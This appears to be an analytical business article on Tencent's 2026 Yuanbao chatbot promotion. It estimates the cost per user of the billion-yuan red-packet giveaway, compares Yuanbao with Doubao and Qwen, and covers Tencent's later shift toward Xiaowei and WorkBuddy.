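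A channel can get people to try an assistant, but product quality has to explain some of why they keep opening it twice a day for months. Sacra pointed to Doubao's voice chat and image tools and cited a QuestMobile finding that about 40% of the people who left DeepSeek, itself a strong assistant, moved to Doubao. Diandian credited Doubao's growth after the holiday to Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance text-to-video model released on 12 February.

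Doubao's users also stayed when ByteDance began charging some of them in May 2026, with subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. 强调Next cited an estimate that Doubao lost 6.1 million monthly users that month, and a poll of more than 90,000 people in which 43% said they wouldn't pay. But QuestMobile's figures showed Doubao with 23 million more users in May than in March. Yuanbao, which was free, doesn't seem to have benefited, since Xsignal's data showed it shrinking that spring.

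It is less clear how much of this quality comes from the underlying model. Yuanbao also offered a DeepSeek model, yet people opened DeepSeek's own app 65.9 times a month and Yuanbao 38.7 times. DeepSeek had no giant social network or large holiday promotion behind it, but *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) noted that its user base held steady. Some of the difference must come from the users rather than the product, because people who seek out DeepSeek probably want an assistant more than people who install Yuanbao for a red packet. Still, the comparison suggests that Tencent could not catch up just by offering a good model and paying people to visit.

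The most likely explanation is a combination of distribution and product. Douyin steadily brought people to try Doubao, at little cost to ByteDance, and enough of them found a reason to use it every day. Yuanbao's visitors arrived in one burst, and most came for the money.

ByteDance's advantage was weaker at work, where people are less likely to watch short videos. 字母榜's *豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026) described Alibaba and Tencent as having lost the chatbot competition to ByteDance and moved on to AI office tools. By October, Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, had 36.7 million monthly users and Doubao's office product had 19.3 million, according to QuestMobile figures in 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Alibaba's office product led with 46.7 million.

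## What did each new user cost, and how did Tencent judge the result?

Tencent paid roughly 12 yuan ($1.80) for each monthly user Yuanbao had gained by the end of February 2026, and 22 yuan ($3.10) for each one who remained in June. Each additional daily user cost about 500 yuan, based on usage after it had settled following the holiday. In November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that Yuanbao had fallen short of expectations and that the company had cut its spending on the app. Tencent's total spending on AI was still rising fast.

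### Dividing a billion yuan by the new users

The cost per new user is the cost of the giveaway divided by the difference between the number of users before and after it. The cost used here is 1 billion yuan, which assumes Tencent paid out the whole sum. It leaves out advertising, staff time and the computing power for a billion AI tasks.

The number of users before the giveaway is the weakest part of the estimate of cost per new user. Caixin Global's count of nearly 33 million monthly users dates from September 2025, four months before the draws began. Parameter's *Tencent stock gaming and AI propel earnings past Wall Street expectations* gave 32 million for the same month but didn't name the firm that counted them. If 33 million is right and the number stayed the same until February, Tencent's figure of 114 million means Yuanbao gained 81 million users at about 12 yuan each. With Xsignal's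 estimate of 79 million for June, the gain is 46 million users at about 22 yuan each.

These calculations combine figures from sources that count users differently. Xsignal's June totals for Doubao and DeepSeek were 27% to 38% higher than QuestMobile's. If the September figure came from a firm that counts users the way QuestMobile does, Xsignal would probably have put Yuanbao at 42 to 46 million users that month. Yuanbao would then have gained 33 to 37 million users by June, at a cost of 27 to 30 yuan each.

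QuestMobile's daily figures avoid this problem because they include January. Yuanbao averaged 7.0 million daily users in January and 17.2 million in February, so the one-billion-yuan giveaway cost 98 yuan per additional daily user. After the holiday, the average settled at about 9 million, a gain of about 2 million over January, which puts the cost at about 500 yuan each. This last figure is imprecise, because the cost would be nearly 670 yuan if the true gain was 1.5 million and 400 yuan if it was 2.5 million.

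The same arithmetic for Alibaba's Qwen, using its announced budget of 3 billion yuan, gives a useful comparison.

| Cost of each additional user | Yuanbao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly user, February | 12 yuan | 12 yuan |
| Monthly user, June | 22 yuan | at most 23 yuan |
| Daily user, February average | 98 yuan | 93 yuan |
| Daily user, after the holiday | about 500 yuan | about 120 yuan |

In February, Tencent and Alibaba spent about the same amount for each user they gained. Afterwards, however, Tencent had spent four times as much as Alibaba for each additional person who opened its app on an ordinary day. The monthly figures don't show this gap because they include people who rarely open the apps.

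Whether 500 yuan is expensive depends on how much a daily user is worth to Tencent. Yuanbao was a free chatbot, and Tencent had to pay for the computing power used to answer every question. If Yuanbao had become anything like a second WeChat, it could have earned back 500 yuan per user quickly. Tencent's 2025 revenue came to about 530 yuan per WeChat account, based on its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, although much of that came from overseas games and business customers.

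### Users who would have come anyway

All these figures are calculated as if the giveaway brought in every user Yuanbao gained. Some of those people would have installed it without a red packet, because AI assistants were becoming more popular and Tencent was also advertising Yuanbao in other ways. If 60% would have installed it anyway, the giveaway brought in only 40% of the new users, and the cost per user is 2.5 times as high. A monthly user in February then cost 31 yuan instead of 12, and one still using Yuanbao in June cost 54 yuan instead of 22. If 80% would have installed it anyway, the cost is five times as high, or 62 and 109 yuan.

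The estimated cost per user could also be too high. Alibaba was giving away three times as much money that month, and ByteDance had the Spring Festival Gala. Without red packets of its own, Yuanbao might have lost users to both. If it would otherwise have shrunk from 33 million monthly users to 25 million by June, the giveaway accounted for 54 million of its 79 million users in June, at less than 19 yuan each.

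Tencent could measure the effect of the rewards with a randomised test, withholding them from some people chosen at random and later comparing those people with everyone else. It could easily hide the draws from a random 1% of existing users, but that would show only whether rewards made those users more active. To measure how many new users the rewards attracted, Tencent would have to withhold them from whole cities.

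In a hypothetical experiment, Tencent randomly chooses two sets of cities, each with 250,000 Yuanbao users in January, and spends 10 million yuan on red packets in only one set. By June, that set has 500,000 users and the other has 400,000. The red packets therefore brought in 100,000 extra users, at 100 yuan each. A before-and-after comparison would give a cost of only 40 yuan each, because it would count all 250,000 new users in the first set, including the 150,000 expected without red packets.

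Even that test would be imperfect, because people can send red packets to other cities. A student in a city with rewards might send one to her parents in a city without them. If they then installed Yuanbao, the city without rewards would gain users because of the giveaway, and the giveaway's effect would look smaller than it was. Tencent could limit the problem by restricting where people could claim red packets.

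Neither the closing figures that Deep News reported nor the published reports of Lau's remarks in November include such a comparison. Tencent may still have run one, since the results could help it plan its next promotion. Without those results, the cost of each user who joined because of the red packets remains unknown, and 12 yuan is probably too low an estimate.

### The giveaway in Tencent's accounts

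A billion yuan is a small amount for Tencent. Its revenue in 2025 was 751.8 billion yuan, or about a billion every twelve hours, and it spent 41.7 billion yuan on selling and marketing that year.

Tencent's selling and marketing expenses rose 44% from a year earlier to 11.3 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, which included the giveaway. On the *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's chief financial officer attributed the increase to promoting AI apps and games, including new games. If Tencent recorded the full one billion yuan as marketing, the red packets made up about 9% of the quarter's total and 29% of the increase. But the total was lower than the previous quarter's 13.0 billion yuan, so the accounts don't show an obvious jump from the giveaway.

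Tencent reports the cost of its new AI products separately. On the company's results call in March 2026, Lau said the 18 billion yuan reported for 2025 covered only Hunyuan and Yuanbao, not AI features in older products or the computing power Tencent rents to cloud customers. He compared the spending to buying equipment or a stake in another company, because Tencent was paying in advance for something it expected to earn money from later. He said the spending would more than double in 2026.

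For 2026, the cost is the difference between Tencent's operating profit with and without its new AI products. These now also include the coding assistant CodeBuddy, the office assistant WorkBuddy, and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat. All amounts are in yuan.

| Quarter | Selling and marketing | Change from a year earlier | Cost of new AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 13.0 billion | +26% | 7.0 billion (Hunyuan and Yuanbao only) |
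| January–March 2026 | 11.3 billion | +44% | 8.8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about 11.9 billion | +26% | 10.5 billion |
| July–September 2026 | 12.1 billion | +6% | 15.2 billion |

The second-quarter AI figure comes from AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings*, a summary of that quarter's call. The marketing figure for the same quarter is an estimate based on Tencent's 2025 totals and the growth rate.

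Over the nine months, new AI products reduced Tencent's operating profit by 34.5 billion yuan, and the red packets were equal to about 3% of that. In the third quarter alone, the products cost Tencent 15.2 billion yuan, or about a billion every six days. Most of this money did not go on attracting users. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese business blogger's account of the November earnings call, reports that only about 2 billion yuan of the third-quarter cost was a gross loss, before research and marketing. Research accounted for most of the rest. Tencent's total research spending rose 42% to 32.4 billion yuan that quarter.

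Tencent's marketing spending rose slightly between the first and third quarters of 2026, which doesn't support the blogger 卫夕指北's conclusion, drawn from slower growth in that spending, that Tencent had clearly cut back on promotion. Year-on-year growth slowed largely because Tencent had already begun to spend more in the second half of 2025. Tencent may well have cut Yuanbao's advertising and spent the money on other products. The blogger still saw many advertisements for WorkBuddy.

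Tencent spent far more on data centres and chips than on the giveaway. Its capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 红星资本局's *腾讯总裁刘炽平：元宝没达到最初预期* (2026). At that rate, it spent an amount equal to the giveaway's budget every 27 hours. Tencent went from net cash of 146.9 billion yuan at the end of March to net debt of 13.7 billion at the end of September. Management expected the pressure from this investment to ease gradually by 2028, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯业绩会重申组织重构 预计2028年投资压力缓解* (2026).

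### What Martin Lau said in November

On the earnings call of 18 November 2026, Lau told analysts worried about Tencent's AI spending, "You could say Yuanbao was not as successful as we expected" (translated from a quotation published by 卫夕指北). He added that Tencent had substantially reduced its spending on the app.

He also said Yuanbao's aim had changed. TechNode reported that its focus had moved from gaining users to improving its capabilities, while IT Home reported more cautiously that user numbers were no longer the only goal. In either version, Tencent had stopped judging Yuanbao mainly by user numbers, the measure the giveaway was best at raising.

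In the reported remarks, Lau gave no figures for Tencent's expectations, the size of the cut, or how many people still used Yuanbao, and he didn't mention the red packets. He was discussing the app as a whole, which Tencent had supported with advertising, new features and better models as well as cash. His remarks are strong evidence that Tencent was disappointed with Yuanbao, but weaker evidence of what management thought of the giveaway.

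In March, a month after the giveaway, Lau was already saying that some observers focused too much on chatbots as the only way to bring AI to people, and that chatbots competed mainly with search engines. He said Tencent was still looking for "product market fit" for Yuanbao, the point at which a product meets a need many people share. He also hoped that group chat would make people use the app more and stay longer. By the second-quarter call, according to AlphaSense, Tencent was moving money within its AI budget because WorkBuddy was growing quickly. Management also suggested that features developed for Yuanbao could go into WeChat, WorkBuddy and other products.

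In January, Pony Ma had hoped Yuanbao would repeat the success of WeChat's red packets, but its new role was narrower. Tencent gave it an AI search service, which other internet companies could also use. 卫夕指北 reported that in late October a Tencent Cloud executive said Yuanbao would become a personal assistant for specialist fields, and that notes from a management meeting described it as an adviser on decisions and information. An advice and search app can be useful without reaching as many people as WeChat's red packets did.

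Ma sounded much more worried than he had in January. On 11 November, he told staff at the company's anniversary event that managers who guarded their own territory must not stand in the way of change. Notes that Tencent published five days later described the AI revolution as a matter of life and death, according to *China Entrepreneur* magazine's *“腾讯到了生死存亡”，马化腾亮牌* (2026). In the reported passages, Ma did not link his remark about territory to the clash between WeChat and Yuanbao in February.

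### Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat

On the same day, Tencent announced that Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, the first figure it had published for the assistant, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). Testers could reach Xiaowei from more than thirty places in WeChat, including the Moments feed, official accounts and short videos.

The 30 million were people who "interacted" with Xiaowei, and the reports of the call don't define an interaction. Someone who taps a suggested question under a video may count the same as someone who asks the assistant to plan a holiday. Yuanbao's users had at least chosen to open a separate app, so comparing the two totals may make Xiaowei look more popular than it is.

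Lau also expected Xiaowei to cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had earlier in the year, even if Tencent opened it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users. Tencent hasn't published Yuanbao's cost separately, but all its new AI products together reduced profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter. If Yuanbao cost less than that, Xiaowei would cost less than about 6 yuan a quarter per WeChat user, and probably much less, because Hunyuan accounted for a large part of the total.

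Lau set an easy target, though, if he was comparing Xiaowei with Yuanbao in the first quarter, when Yuanbao's costs may have included the entire billion-yuan giveaway. Whether his forecast holds also depends on how often people use Xiaowei and what they ask it to do.

Xiaowei is cheap partly because Tencent has kept it simple. It uses WeLM, a fairly small language model that the WeChat team developed for its own needs, and Lau expected some of the processing to move to users' phones later. When an analyst compared it with Muse, Meta's more capable personal agent, Lau agreed that Xiaowei was weaker but said Tencent had deliberately chosen to give everyone on WeChat a good enough assistant before adding more powerful features. He expected Xiaowei to match Muse within a year to eighteen months.

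Tencent also has a clearer way to make money from Xiaowei than it had with Yuanbao. If the assistant orders a meal through a restaurant's mini-program, WeChat can charge the restaurant for the referral. Lau said WeChat currently earns several hundred billion yuan a year in revenue, and an increase of 10% or 20% would be considerable. Tencent can only hope for this revenue now, as it could only hope for Yuanbao's growth in January, but Lau thought the company would have a much clearer idea of the prospects within six to twelve months.

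Xiaowei is close to what Ma Jinnan recommended in February, when he argued that Tencent should build AI into WeChat instead of trying to move people to another app. It doesn't necessarily contradict what Pony Ma told staff in January, because he had ruled out a single central entrance to AI in WeChat, and Tencent put Xiaowei in dozens of smaller places.

### Does Yuanbao's decline count against Tencent's AI?

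One could argue that Yuanbao's decline shows only that red packets were a poor way to build an audience for a chatbot, and is no guide to the rest of Tencent's AI work. Lau's account fits this view. He contrasted Yuanbao's disappointing result with WorkBuddy's success, and 红星资本局 took that success as confirmation that Tencent's AI investment was creating value.

Eight months after its launch in March, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, and its third-quarter revenue was over five times that of the second. Its customers included 60% of China's hundred largest companies. Lau said its revenue over the previous seven days was equivalent to more than $500 million a year. WorkBuddy does paid office work, where customers can easily see whether the AI has saved time, whereas with Yuanbao, Tencent had to persuade people to change a habit.

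卫夕指北 pointed out that the seven days behind the revenue figure fell around the launch of a new model and the end of a free period on 15 November, so the week may have been unusually good. The figure is also gross revenue, and Tencent may have to pay part of it to the companies whose models WorkBuddy uses. Revenue of $500 million a year is less than 1 billion yuan a quarter, while new AI products cost Tencent 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter. WorkBuddy's sales show that people will pay for a Tencent AI product, but it is not yet clear that the investment as a whole will be profitable.

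WorkBuddy's free period shows that Tencent hadn't given up subsidies but had changed what it gave away. Like Alibaba's vouchers, and unlike a cash prize, free use of an office assistant is valuable only to people who will use the product.

Still, the red packets don't fully explain Yuanbao's results, because the quality of Tencent's AI also affected how many visitors stayed. Tencent rebuilt the system for training its Hunyuan models in February, the month of the giveaway. Lau said in March that the new model, Hunyuan 3, would make Yuanbao noticeably better, and Tencent released a preview of the much improved model in April. The giveaway was poorly timed because millions of people first tried the app about two months before that release.

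A later giveaway might have kept more of the new users, but there was probably a limit to how many. Tencent added the Hunyuan 3 preview to the app that spring, yet Yuanbao still had fewer than 80 million monthly users in June, well below its February total, according to Xsignal. People who had already left may never have noticed the improvement, and Doubao was also getting better over the same months.

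Investors had larger concerns than Yuanbao. Tencent's shares fell 6.7% the day after the results, to their lowest price of 2026. *China Entrepreneur* attributed the fall to lower profits and worries about the supply of AI chips. Two days before the call, the US government had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lau said the restriction would affect Hunyuan's training and could delay its next version. Yuanbao and Tencent's other AI products use Hunyuan, so the restriction may affect their future more than the money spent on red packets.
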